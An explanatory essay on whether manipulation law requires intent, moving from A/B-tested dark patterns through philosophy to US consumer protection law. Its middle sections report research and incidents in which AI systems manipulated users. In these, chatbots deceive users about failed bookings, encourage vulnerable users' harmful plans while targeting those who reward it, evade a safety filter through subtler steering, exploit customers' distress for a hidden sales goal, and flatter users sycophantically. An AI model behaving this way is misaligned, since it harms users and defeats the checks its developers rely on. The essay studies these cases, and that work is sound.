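# Does the law of manipulation require intent, and can it reach AI systems that manipulate without any?

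## What do "manipulation", "intent" and "optimizer" mean in this question?

Manipulation is influence on a person's choice that bypasses or impairs their judgment. In financial markets, it means conduct that creates a false price or a false impression of supply and demand. The United States and the European Union both forbid some kinds of manipulation, through consumer protection law, rules on website design, financial-market law and, in the EU, the AI Act, a 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. These laws differ on whether someone must have intended to manipulate. The difference matters more now that companies leave many decisions about what people see to optimizers. An optimizer is a system adjusted, by training or automated testing, to raise a measured score such as profit, clicks or user ratings. It can come to manipulate people because doing so raises the score, even though no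 person designed or wanted that behaviour. This is called emergent manipulation.

Automated A/B testing is about the simplest example. An online shop prepares two versions of a page, and software shows each to a different random sample of visitors. In one case described in Deceptive Design's *The rise of deceptive patterns*, visitors to one version read that 20 other people are looking at the item, and visitors to the other read that only two are left in stock. The software counts the purchases and reports which version did better. Facebook's and Google's advertising tools also act on the result. Harry Brignull, the designer who founded the Deceptive Design website, explains in the site's *AI, hypernudging and system-level deceptive patterns* that a business can load a batch of variants and press "run", and the software then picks the winner and shows it to everyone without further input.

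Now suppose that a shop manager does the same with checkout pages to find one that sells well. One variant comes from a standard template and has a small, pre-ticked box that adds a $12 warranty to the order. It wins, and the software installs it for all customers. Some of them pay for a warranty they never noticed. The page is a dark pattern, an interface design that steers users into choices they would not otherwise make, but nobody at the shop picked it because it was misleading.

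### How a score produces behaviour nobody specified

Suppose 1,000 people see each version of the page. On the version with an empty box, 30 people tick it because they want the warranty. On the version with the box already ticked, those 30 leave it ticked, and so do another 90 who never notice it. The software compares 120 sales with 30 and doesn't record why people bought. Deceptive Design makes the same point in general terms, that an A/B test measures how a design performs on the chosen metric and not whether it is good for the user. A page that mixes honest persuasion with a trick can also gain sales from both, since the trick can catch visitors whom the persuasion missed.

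Machine learning applies this kind of selection on a far larger scale. A modern recommender system or language model contains a very large set of adjustable numbers. During training, the system produces an output and receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Engineers choose the training data and how outputs are scored, but they do not write the resulting behaviour and often cannot work it out by inspecting the numbers afterwards.

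*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) uses incentives to describe what can go wrong. A system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour increases its reward in training. Where the reward depends on what people do, one way to increase it is to change the people. A recommender scored on watch time might do well by steering users into a long video series, because people who have already put hours into something tend to continue. A system that adds up its reward over many steps could also gradually make a user addicted, which no single recommendation can do. Engineers can create the same pressure without noticing. If they repeatedly retrain and retune a system and keep whichever version earns the most, that process is itself an optimizer, even when the system optimizes only for the next click.

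It is harder to say how often this happens in commercial practice. Carroll and colleagues point to the spread of clickbait and angry posts, which platforms have had to reduce by hand, but they count it only as some evidence because the dynamics of social networks could explain part of it. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz write that dark patterns are "presumably" multiplying because firms' own A/B tests have shown them to maximize profit. They say "presumably" because the tests are secret. The legal scholar Lauren Willis goes much further in *Deception by Design*, arguing that when deceiving consumers is profitable, algorithms optimized only for profit will inevitably deceive. Her argument is persuasive if the software can reach a deceptive variant and the deception is still profitable once the score counts refunds and complaints. The template in the shop's batch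 met the first condition, and a warranty that few customers think about again would probably meet the second.

### What a person had in mind, and about what

Lawyers rank the mental states a law can require. The Model Penal Code, a 1962 template for American criminal statutes, defines the top four levels, and civil law uses most of the same words, often more loosely. The bottom level, strict liability, requires no particular mental state.

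| Rung | Meaning | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Acting in order to bring the result about | The manager has the box ticked in advance so that customers will buy a warranty without noticing |
| Knowledge | Being practically certain of the result without aiming at it | The manager cares only about revenue, but has read a survey in which most warranty buyers were unaware of their purchase, and keeps the page |
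| Recklessness | Going ahead despite an obvious or known risk | An engineer warns that the test may pick a misleading page, and the manager starts it with no check in place |
| Negligence | Failing to take the care that a reasonable person would take | The risk never crosses the manager's mind, and nobody looks at the winning page |
| Strict liability | Liability without proof of any fault | The manager reviews every page carefully, misses a flaw that no reasonable reviewer would have caught, and the shop is liable anyway |

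American fraud law requires a guilty state of mind called scienter, which means intent to deceive or, in most courts, recklessness. The line between recklessness and negligence can therefore decide a case. The manager in the original story looks negligent. But once it is common knowledge in the trade that unsupervised tests tend to select dark patterns, the risk starts to look obvious and the same conduct begins to look reckless.

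The ladder doesn't fully define intent, because intent is always intent to do or cause something. A law may require a person to intend the act, the influence, the deception or the harm, and whether the shop manager had the required intent depends on which one it is.

The act is publishing the page. The manager meant to publish whichever page won, but not this page in particular, so even here a court would have to decide how specific the intent must be. The influence is getting more visitors to buy, which the manager wanted, since that was the purpose of the test. The deception is causing customers to believe they are buying one thing when they are buying two, which the manager did not intend. The harm is the $12 that people spent on something they did not want, and the manager did not intend that either. A person can also intend to deceive without intending harm. Someone might do this by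 lying to a partner about an upcoming visit from his mother, to get the house cleaned.

A person can therefore act with purpose as to one thing and a less culpable mental state as to another. The manager acted with purpose as to the influence but with negligence, or at most recklessness, as to the deception. A statute that requires intent to influence would reach the shop, but one that requires intent to deceive would not. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk 2024) describes automated A/B testing in much the same way. Somebody aimed at the effect on the audience but did not intend the means that produced it.

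### Rival accounts of manipulation

Philosophers disagree about whether the warranty page is manipulation. The best-known account in digital ethics suggests that it is not, or not quite. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Influence is covert if people are unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying to understand their own choice. This separates manipulation from persuasion, which offers reasons, and from coercion, which removes options, because both are open. In their view, the harm lies in the loss of autonomy, so even a manipulator who steers people toward healthier food does them some wrong, although a greater benefit may justify it.

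The ticked box is covert, at least for customers who miss it, and it exploits a weakness, inattention, but the intention is missing. Susser and colleagues give a second definition, for online manipulation, which omits the word "intentionally" and refers to using information technology to influence people covertly. But its words "using" and "targeting" still imply an aim, and the manager was not trying to hide anything.

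Critics have mostly attacked the other half of the account. Klenk objects in *(Online) Manipulation* that some manipulation is perfectly visible. One of his examples, borrowed from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, is a father who repeatedly tells his daughter that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she travels to New York, until guilt makes her cancel the trip. Subscriptions that take a minute to start and an exhausting hour to cancel are another case, since customers know exactly what the company is doing to them. Susser and colleagues suspect that in such cases someone tried to conceal a strategy and failed, and they argue that an influence people can see becomes one more thing for them to weigh. That argument works better for the father than for the subscription, because customers may weigh the cancellation procedure and still give up halfway through.

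Klenk's own account requires neither secrecy nor malice. Influence is manipulative if it aims to be effective and the influencer did not choose the means in order to reveal reasons to the person. Klenk first called such influence "careless" and later "indifferent". *Rethinking Manipulation* explains that "careless" made people picture someone lazy, whereas manipulators often plan with great care. The warranty page fits the account easily, since its goal was sales and it went live because of its sales figures. Whether it helped customers see why they might want a warranty played no part. Klenk adds that one can read the account without any mental states, by looking at the function of a design feature instead of someone's motive. It then covers the software as well as the manager.

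Klenk's account may cover too much. If a scrupulously honest page had won the same test, the software would have installed it for the same reason, its sales, and with the same indifference, so that page might count as manipulative too. Klenk concedes that generative AI systems might turn out to be manipulative by definition, which would make the label useless. As a first remedy, he suggests comparing the actual output with the one that would have been chosen if the aim had been to reveal reasons, and treating a gap between them as a sign of indifference. An honest winner would pass this check and the page with the ticked box would fail it. But the check makes the account depend more on what the page is like than on why it was chosen.

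The philosopher Marcia Baron takes a position between these two. She thinks manipulation does have a mental element, but a modest one. The manipulator must intend to get the other person to do something and must show too little concern for that person as an agent, but need not think "I am manipulating her". Carroll and colleagues summarize the view as an intent to achieve an aim combined with recklessness about how to achieve it. The shop manager could meet this standard, but the software could not unless it has intentions.

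In a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), Jessica Pepp and three co-authors ask whether that last restriction is worth keeping. They see three ways of making sense of talk about manipulative machines. The existing concept may already include them. The talk may instead be loose but useful, as when people speak of a crime scene "suggesting" what happened. Or philosophers could revise the concept to better serve the purposes people need it for, which Pepp and her co-authors find the most promising option.

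Their revision starts from definitions that look only at the effect on the victim, such as Barnhill's, on which manipulation makes people's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. Taken alone, such definitions are too broad. A streak of mud that a superstitious pedestrian mistakes for a crack in the pavement gives her a false belief and a groundless fear, but no one would say that the mud manipulated her. So Pepp and co-authors add a condition that a feature manipulates only if it is there partly because it tends to have that kind of influence. The mud does not meet this condition. The ticked box does, because it is on the site as a result of its effect on customers, and it would do so even if a typing error had first put the tick there, provided that the test then kept it because it increased sales. An honest page that wins the test does not manipulate either, since it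 does not impair anyone's judgment.

This account handles the A/B case better than the earlier ones. Its defenders also argue that it is more practical, because regulators would no longer have to make fallible judgments about what someone was thinking. But calling a person manipulative is ordinarily a reproach, and if the concept applies equally to a manager, a ranking algorithm and an advertising industry, we can no longer use it to identify whom to reproach. Pepp and co-authors themselves doubt that there is a single everyday concept of manipulation.

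Carroll and colleagues sort existing definitions of manipulation along four axes (incentive, intent, covertness and harm) without choosing one, and show that each axis is awkward both to include and to leave out. The A/B case clearly involves incentive, because the metric rewarded the misleading page. It was covert for the customers who missed the box, though Carroll and colleagues note that people can be ignorant of many things about a system, including that it is running at all, and that it is unclear which kind of ignorance should count. Harm requires a comparison with how people would have fared otherwise. That baseline is very hard to establish for a recommender that shapes someone's tastes over years, but it is unusually easy in the shop, because a random half of the visitors saw the plain page.

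It is unclear whether the shop's software has intent. Carroll and colleagues say, roughly, that a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects its objective. They make no claim about consciousness and insist that designers remain responsible. Software that compares two sales counts hardly plans. But it would drop the ticked box as soon as the box stopped selling, and responding to results in this way is close to one of the technical tests for agency that researchers have proposed. Ignoring intent altogether would also be a problem, because the software would then count as manipulative even during the trial, when it showed the misleading page to some visitors at random to test it. Carroll and colleagues think it too sweeping to call a system manipulative for something it did once while exploring. The description becomes apt when the behaviour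 is systematic, which in the shop means after the misleading page has won the trial.

In her chapter of the volume edited by Jongepier and Klenk, Barnhill warns philosophers against getting stuck in such boundary disputes. She suggests it is more useful to ask what worries people when they call an influence manipulative, and then whether influence of that form is objectionable and why. Legislators can likewise prohibit a particular design, an effect on consumers, or an act done with a certain state of mind without defining manipulation. For example, under the EU's 2011 Consumer Rights Directive, if a trader infers consent to an extra charge from a default option that the customer had to reject, the customer is entitled to a refund of that charge. The shop would therefore owe its customers $12 each, whatever the manager intended and whether or not the page counts as manipulation.

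## Do AI systems learn to manipulate people when nobody meant them to?

In experiments, AI systems have learned to manipulate people without anyone intending it, and a milder version of the problem has reached a product with hundreds of millions of users. Unlike the software in the warranty example, which could only choose between pages that people had already written, a language model writes its own text. If training rewards it for pleasing people, it can learn to write manipulative text that no person drafted.

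It matters legally who knew about such behaviour and when. Emergent manipulation is unforeseen if nobody predicted it and reasonable checks would have missed it, which leaves only strict liability. It is foreseeable if nobody at the company noticed it but earlier research or an ordinary test would have revealed it, which suggests negligence. It is known if someone at the company saw it and the company left it in place, which suggests recklessness or even knowledge. As in the warranty example, a company can move up this ladder of mental states without changing its product, once the risk becomes widely known.

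### Training a chatbot on thumbs up and thumbs down

The founding experiment comes from Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They wanted to know what happens when a developer trains a chatbot on the approval of its own users instead of the judgments of paid reviewers. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already had safety training and mostly behaved well, and trained it in repeated rounds:

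1. The model holds conversations with simulated users. Each conversation starts from a different situation, such as a smoker asking whether it is too late to quit.
2. Another language model, usually a copy of the original Llama, plays the user and rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. Software averages the ratings for each conversation. It treats the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down, and drops the rest.
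4. A training algorithm adjusts the model to make replies like those in the thumbs-up group more likely and replies like those in the thumbs-down group less likely.
5. The adjusted model starts the next round. This continues until the ratings stop rising.

The model varies its replies at random, and each round of training builds on the variants that pleased the simulated users most. None of these steps refers to manipulation, yet harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on.

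The model learned different behavior depending on what users rewarded. In the therapy setting, users described something harmful they badly wanted to do and rated replies that supported them highly, so the model learned to encourage them. When a pharmacist with a gambling problem considered taking medication from work to sell, the trained model called the plan "clever" and advised her to keep an eye on the inventory so that nobody would notice.

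In the booking setting, users asked for help reserving flights, hotels, restaurant tables or event tickets, and the booking tool always returned an error that users could not see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the model admitted the error. The model learned to tell them the booking had gone through, or to keep asking for details as if there had been no error. Sometimes it tried to talk them out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

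The third setting involved people who were unsure about a risky step, such as trying online bingo or skipping their medication. Those who went ahead had a good experience in the simulation and gave higher ratings afterward. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users took the risk. In the political setting, the model already tended to agree with people, and after training it strongly endorsed even their most extreme views.

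### Finding the users who can be exploited

Not everyone who talks to a therapy chatbot rewards bad advice, so Williams and colleagues divided their simulated users into two groups. Most gave high ratings to sound advice. The others, whom the researchers call "gameable", gave high ratings to encouragement, and the chatbot's stored notes about them contained hints that they were gullible or dependent on it. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to pick them out and encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

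This happens because a model scores highest by telling the two groups apart. If it encourages everybody, it loses the approval of the 98%, and if it encourages nobody, it loses the approval of the 2%. The clue it uses doesn't have to relate to vulnerability. In one variant, with equal numbers of each group, the only difference in the notes was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than when the notes described gameable users as gullible.

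Williams and colleagues also had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying. They gave it two versions of a restaurant owner three days off methamphetamine, with different character traits in the notes. The model urged the gameable version to take "a small hit" and steered the other away from the drug. Its reasoning about the first included a need to "validate his beliefs to keep him coming back to therapy". The researchers are cautious about this evidence because they had used an extreme prompt that pressed the model for its deepest motives, and written reasoning does not always reflect what produced the answer.

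### Why the safeguards partly failed

One remedy Williams and colleagues tried was to mix standard safety examples into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the training data. It did improve the model's results on public tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Even without these examples, those tests often showed no change after the harmful training, and they showed no difference from the original model when only 2% of users were gameable. A developer relying on them would have seen user satisfaction rise while the safety scores held steady.

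The second remedy used another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. The team tried four versions of the filter, and it often helped, but none was clearly best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about reservations, but the model learned to talk people out of booking instead. The filter often missed this, although its instructions stated that users could not see the errors and that hiding them was deception. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught the blatant cases, but the model still drifted toward harm by learning from the borderline conversations that got through.

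Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected manipulation to emerge, but they did not expect their filter to fail. They thought it would work in every setting as long as the judge could see the tool errors. The subtle steering in the booking setting is therefore probably the clearest case of unforeseen manipulation in this research, although the team was looking for manipulation and had told its checker what to look for. Developers have been able to read about this result since November 2024.

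### How realistic was the experiment?

The experiment shows that manipulation can emerge, but not how often it does in practice. The users were language models predicting how a person would rate a reply. The scenarios were also unrealistic, since booking tools do not fail every time and gamblers do not reliably have a good time and then thank the chatbot. Williams and colleagues acknowledge both points. The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges because training on longer ones was too unstable to produce much. The models were small by today's standards, although the effect appeared again in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one about three times the size of the Llama model.

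The most important assumption is that some real people reward a chatbot for harming them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for it. The study covered 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where several of the researchers work. It used software to flag conversations that could lead people to hold false beliefs, adopt value judgments that were not their own, or act against their values. The most common kind of severe case, which concerned false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those flagged as moderate or severe received thumbs up more often than average.

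Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores replies during training as a stand-in for human judgment. Although it had been built to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, it sometimes preferred the riskier reply. Much of what the study flagged was not manipulation. Many users asked for a complete script for a message to a partner and got one, and some people may want to be told what to do. The researchers also measured the potential for harm and only occasionally saw actual harm. Still, the results make the 2% scenario look plausible, because a score based on thumbs up would push a model toward these conversations.

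A system trained to maximize time spent would probably learn to manipulate people too. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed real chat logs, some with tens of thousands of messages. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. After the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience, it was more than 50% longer. These are correlations, and people who are already absorbed in a conversation may be the ones who bring romance into it. But training that rewards longer conversations could still reinforce these behaviours, because it also works from correlations.

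### Competing for customers, voters and attention

A business might optimize for things other than approval. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over a simulated audience. The models wrote sales pitches for real Amazon products, campaign statements for real candidates, or social media posts about real news stories. Another language model played 20 audience members with different personalities, who compared two versions, commented on them and picked one. Training then made the models more likely to produce the winning version. In a second method, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful throughout.

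A separate AI checker, whose accuracy El and Zou confirmed with human reviewers, looked for problems before and after training. These are the shares of messages it flagged under the second method:

| Task | Problem | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Misrepresenting the product | 0.91% → 1.27% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections | Disinformation | 5.70% → 7.23% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Elections | Populist rhetoric | 26.69% → 29.87% | 23.02% → 24.97% |
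| Social media | Disinformation | 1.66% → 4.79% | 7.78% → 5.53% |
| Social media | Encouraging unsafe acts | 1.60% → 1.86% | 0.98% → 1.37% |

In one sales example, the original model's pitch did not include what a watch case was made of. After training, its pitch advertised "soft and flexible silicone", which appears nowhere in the product description. El and Zou note that such a claim could be unlawful under the main US statute on deceptive trade practices.

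El and Zou conclude that competitive training consistently makes models less honest and less safe, but their results don't support a claim that strong. Their summary pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods, and the 14% amounts to about three more misleading pitches per thousand. Qwen's pitches became more misleading but hardly won more often. Llama's posts won more often and contained less disinformation. El and Zou also showed Llama's sales pitches to real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons. This confirms that the training made the pitches more persuasive, but not that people liked the misleading parts, since the checker flagged fewer than 3% of the pitches.

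The reliable result is that misleading claims became more common in most cases, even though the developers had told the models to be truthful. A company in this position could honestly say that it had forbidden the behaviour. It would have more trouble saying that nobody could have known, because an automated check comparing each pitch with the product description would have found the invented claim about silicone.

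Newer models can exploit customers without any extra training. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as customer service assistants, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash. They first recorded which of two options each model recommended when it had no sales goal, then added one sentence to its hidden instructions telling it to get the customer to choose the other option. In one case, an airline customer who was very short of money had to choose between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher. Before this change, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. Afterward, it cited the customer's tight finances as a reason to take the voucher.

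Of the 15 models, 14 pushed the hidden goal, and 12 used the customer's distress or money trouble to do so, though the added sentence contained no instruction to exploit either. Among the nine open-source models, the rate of such exploitation was 10.4 percentage points higher when customers mentioned money trouble than when they said money was no issue, and anxiety raised it by 6.7 points. Customers who admitted to knowing little were exploited slightly less than those who claimed to know a lot. GPT-6.1-sol pushed the goal in at most 2.1% of replies, so a developer can evidently build a model that rarely does so.

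Jiang and colleagues tested existing assistants without training them further, so their study cannot show where the behaviour came from. It does closely reproduce the shop manager's position. The business intends to influence the customer's choice, but it has not asked the assistant to exploit anyone's distress and may never read the conversations where the assistant does so.

### Training on real users

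Meta has run this kind of training on real people. Users of its chatbot can put a heart on a reply, and in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which replies would get one. They trained a larger chatbot using that prediction together with scores for helpfulness and safety. A moderate version gave the prediction a small weight, and an aggressive version gave it three times as much. They compared both with the original chatbot in a live A/B test, with at least a million prompts for each.

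The aggressive version earned 28% more hearts, and the moderate one 9.7% more. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. In the researchers' own tests, the helpfulness score fell by 16% for the aggressive version and 4% for the moderate one. The chatbot's tone became bubblier, and it began to say goodbye unprompted. People often leave a heart at the end of a chat, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to receive one. In the aggressive version, the share of replies containing the word rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the chatbot sometimes said goodbye several turns in a row while the user was still chatting.

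The unwanted goodbye shows the same mechanism operating on real users, since the model learned a behavior that raised the score and that no engineer had wanted. It is hardly manipulation, because it doesn't affect anyone's judgment. A more serious question is whether the warmer tone affected the judgment of people who came for companionship, which the test did not measure.

Han and colleagues saw the problem during testing and treated it as a limit on how strongly to train the model to earn hearts. They preferred the moderate version, which still said "bye" almost three times as often as the original. They found the change in tone partly by reading replies manually, and warn that this does not scale and can miss subtler changes. Even a careful company may therefore release a model to millions of people without knowing everything the training taught it.

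Other companies had trained on user feedback before Meta published its results. Williams and colleagues observe that, up to 2024, the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do something very harmful came from some of the few platforms publicly known to optimize for user feedback. One was Chai, whose developers had described their engagement training in a 2023 paper. Such training could have produced the conversations reported in the press, but nobody has shown that it did.

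### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented case in a major product began on April 24, 2025, when OpenAI started rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model flattered people absurdly. Flattery is not always manipulation, but OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also describes the model as "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". Those effects come much closer to impairing someone's judgment. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28.

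The cause resembled the setup that Williams and colleagues had tested five months earlier. OpenAI had added a new reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. In its early assessment, this and other changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Nobody at the company appears to have wanted a sycophantic model, and its published guidelines for the model prohibited sycophancy.

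What OpenAI knew before the launch is partly in dispute. OpenAI says the standard tests looked good and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but its launch process didn't test for it. It released the update based on the user data and later called that decision "the wrong call".

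*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, gives a less forgiving account of the update. Known internally as HH, the update stood out in the A/B test partly because people were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found that it kept conversations going and validated users too readily. Three employees said the team set up a chat channel before the release to discuss the sycophancy.

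If OpenAI's version is right, the sycophancy was still foreseeable, because a researcher had described the risk in 2021 and Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. If the employees are right, part of the company knew what was wrong with the model, and the decision-makers released it anyway. A court would then have to decide whether the tone team's knowledge counts as the company's. Speaking more broadly about training chatbots to keep people coming back, Gretchen Krueger, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, told the reporters that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen."

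OpenAI replaced HH with GG, an earlier update from late March that was also sycophantic, and this raises a harder problem for the company. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic, which included GG. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company kept GG because an older version would have lost recent gains in mathematics, science and coding. So OpenAI knew about the sycophancy and left it in place to keep those gains, like the manager who cares only about revenue but has read the survey about the warranty.

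However, a company can know that its model flatters people without knowing that it will harm them. Altman and other leaders had received strange emails in March from users who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The company concluded only later that, in Altman's words, "there can be serious problems" for a very small share of users in fragile mental states. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had a mental health crisis while talking with ChatGPT, three of whom died. They could not establish how many of those crises the training caused. GPT-5, which was less validating, replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

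## Does consumer protection law require intent?

Consumer protection law in the United States and the European Union mostly does not require intent. A company can break it by misleading people or treating them unfairly, even if no one there meant to. Mental state matters when a court or agency decides what the company must pay and whether its managers are personally liable.

An older remedy, the private lawsuit for fraud, does require intent. Under American common law, which judges have built up case by case, a cheated customer must prove that the seller made a false statement about something important, knew it was false or was reckless about its truth, and meant the customer to rely on it. The customer must also have relied on it and lost money. The manager whose software chose the page with the ticked warranty box would probably win such a suit, because carelessness falls short of the knowledge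 or recklessness that fraud requires, and few customers would sue over $12 anyway.

### What breaks the law in the United States

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission enforces it, and in a policy statement the FTC (1983) gave deception three elements:

1. A statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers. The agency does not have to show that it actually misled anyone.
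2. It is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably in the circumstances. If the practice mainly affects a particular group, such as the terminally ill, the FTC considers a reasonable member of that group.
3. It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what consumers choose or do about a product or service.

Unfairness has a separate test, which Congress added to Title 15 of the U.S. Code in 1994. A practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

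Neither test mentions intent, and courts have confirmed that none is required. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Freecom Communications, Inc.*, Judge Baldock (2005) considered companies that sold small candy vending machines as a home business. They told buyers that a machine would bring in about $80 a month, but an independent operator testified that his averaged $18. The trial judge had treated the case like a fraud suit and excluded most of the customers' testimony. Writing for a federal appeals court, Baldock explained that this was a mistake because the FTC need not prove scienter (knowing or intentional deception), reliance or injury. Section 5 exists mainly to protect the public, not to punish wrongdoers, so the deciding factor is the likely effect on an ordinary consumer's mind.

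An earlier case is closer to the situation of a company whose AI system writes its advertising. In *Porter & Dietsch v. FTC* (605 F.2d 294, 1979), a retailer had run false advertisements for another firm's weight-loss product. The court held the retailer liable even though the FTC had not shown that it knew the advertisements were false. The court did take the retailer's ignorance into account when it narrowed the order against it to cover only that firm's products.

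These tests fit some emergent manipulation well. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the chatbot reported a failed booking as successful, which was a false statement about the service the user wanted. El and Zou's model made a false claim about a product when it described a watch case as silicone. The deception test is harder to apply to the therapy chatbot, which gave a recovering addict harmful encouragement but no false information about anything for sale. The FTC would probably have to call this conduct unfair. It could argue that the injury is serious and that someone who depends on a chatbot cannot easily resist its advice. The company might answer that users were free to ignore the advice, or that the chatbot helps far more people than it harms.

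Intent still makes deception easier to prove. Under the 1983 statement, if a seller meant to convey a message, the FTC presumes that consumers could reasonably understand it that way and that it would matter to them. The FTC also presumes that a claim matters to consumers if the seller knew, or should have known, that it was false. If a company never planned its chatbot's message, the FTC can't use the presumptions that depend on intent, but the "should have known" presumption would still apply if an ordinary check would have exposed the falsehood.

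### Where mental state returns

The FTC can obtain an order to stop a practice without proving anything about the company's state of mind. It can issue the order itself, after its own proceeding, or ask a court for an injunction. Getting money is harder. Courts used to award refunds along with injunctions, but the Supreme Court unanimously ended this in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*. The court held that a power to seek injunctions does not include a power to obtain money, as TechFreedom (2021), a technology policy think tank, explained in a letter to two senators.

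The FTC now relies on section 19 of the Act to seek refunds. If a company broke a specific rule on unfair or deceptive practices, a court can order refunds regardless of what the company knew. If it broke only the general ban in section 5, the FTC must first obtain a final order telling the company to stop, then show in court that the practice was one that "a reasonable man would have known under the circumstances was dishonest or fraudulent".

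The FTC met this standard in its case against Figgie, a manufacturer that had claimed its heat detectors gave enough warning for people to escape most house fires. According to *What If . . . Section 19 of the FTC Act*, an article from the law firm Kelley Drye, the FTC won an order against these claims and then persuaded a court that the company had acted dishonestly or fraudulently. The court awarded customers millions of dollars.

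It is less clear how the standard would apply to a message that nobody at the company had read. A reasonable person who compared the silicone claim with the product description would see that the claim was false. But the company might rely on the words "under the circumstances" to argue that a reasonable person in its position would never have seen the claim. This argument would be weaker where the behaviour was foreseeable, because a reasonable company would have checked for it.

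Civil penalties, which go to the government and not to customers, depend more directly on knowledge. The U.S. Code provides for them in three situations:

- A company breaks a specific rule with actual knowledge, or "knowledge fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances", that its conduct is unfair or deceptive and that the rule prohibits it.
- The FTC has already issued a final order against a practice, perhaps to a different company, and the company engages in the practice knowing that it is unlawful. Here the knowledge must be actual.
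- A company violates a final order that the FTC issued against it. The statute mentions no mental state at all.

The statute set the maximum penalty at $10,000 per violation, and inflation adjustments have since raised it to more than $50,000. When setting the amount for the first two kinds of penalty, the court must also consider how culpable the company was.

### Amazon and its two scores

In 2023 the FTC sued Amazon and three of its executives, alleging that they had signed people up for Prime, Amazon's subscription service, without their consent and made it hard to cancel. The agency relied on both section 5 and the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA), a 2010 statute on online "negative options", in which a seller treats a customer's silence or inaction as acceptance. ROSCA requires the seller to disclose the important terms clearly before collecting billing information, to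 obtain express informed consent before charging, and to provide a simple way to stop recurring charges. Breaking ROSCA counts as breaking an FTC rule, so the agency can seek refunds and penalties.

The FTC's allegations against Amazon resemble a slow, human version of A/B testing. As the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington described them in *Federal Trade Commission v. Amazon.com, Inc* (2024), the FTC alleged that Amazon judged its Prime team largely by the number of Prime subscribers, and the team that designed its shopping pages partly by how many customer "frustrations" it removed. The design team wanted clearer sign-up pages, but the Prime team resisted the change. In 2020 the Prime team made the price and the button for declining easier to see. Sign-ups fell, and two executives reversed the changes.

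Amazon denied breaking the law and argued that it could not owe penalties because it did not know it was violating ROSCA. It also argued that the statute was too vague for a company to know what counted as "simple" or "clear". Vagueness is a serious objection to liability without intent, since a company that means no harm relies on the law to know where the limits are. The court rejected the vagueness argument in its 2025 decision in *Federal Trade Commission v. Amazon.com, Inc*, because ROSCA sets a standard of conduct in familiar legal terms and some vagueness is unavoidable.

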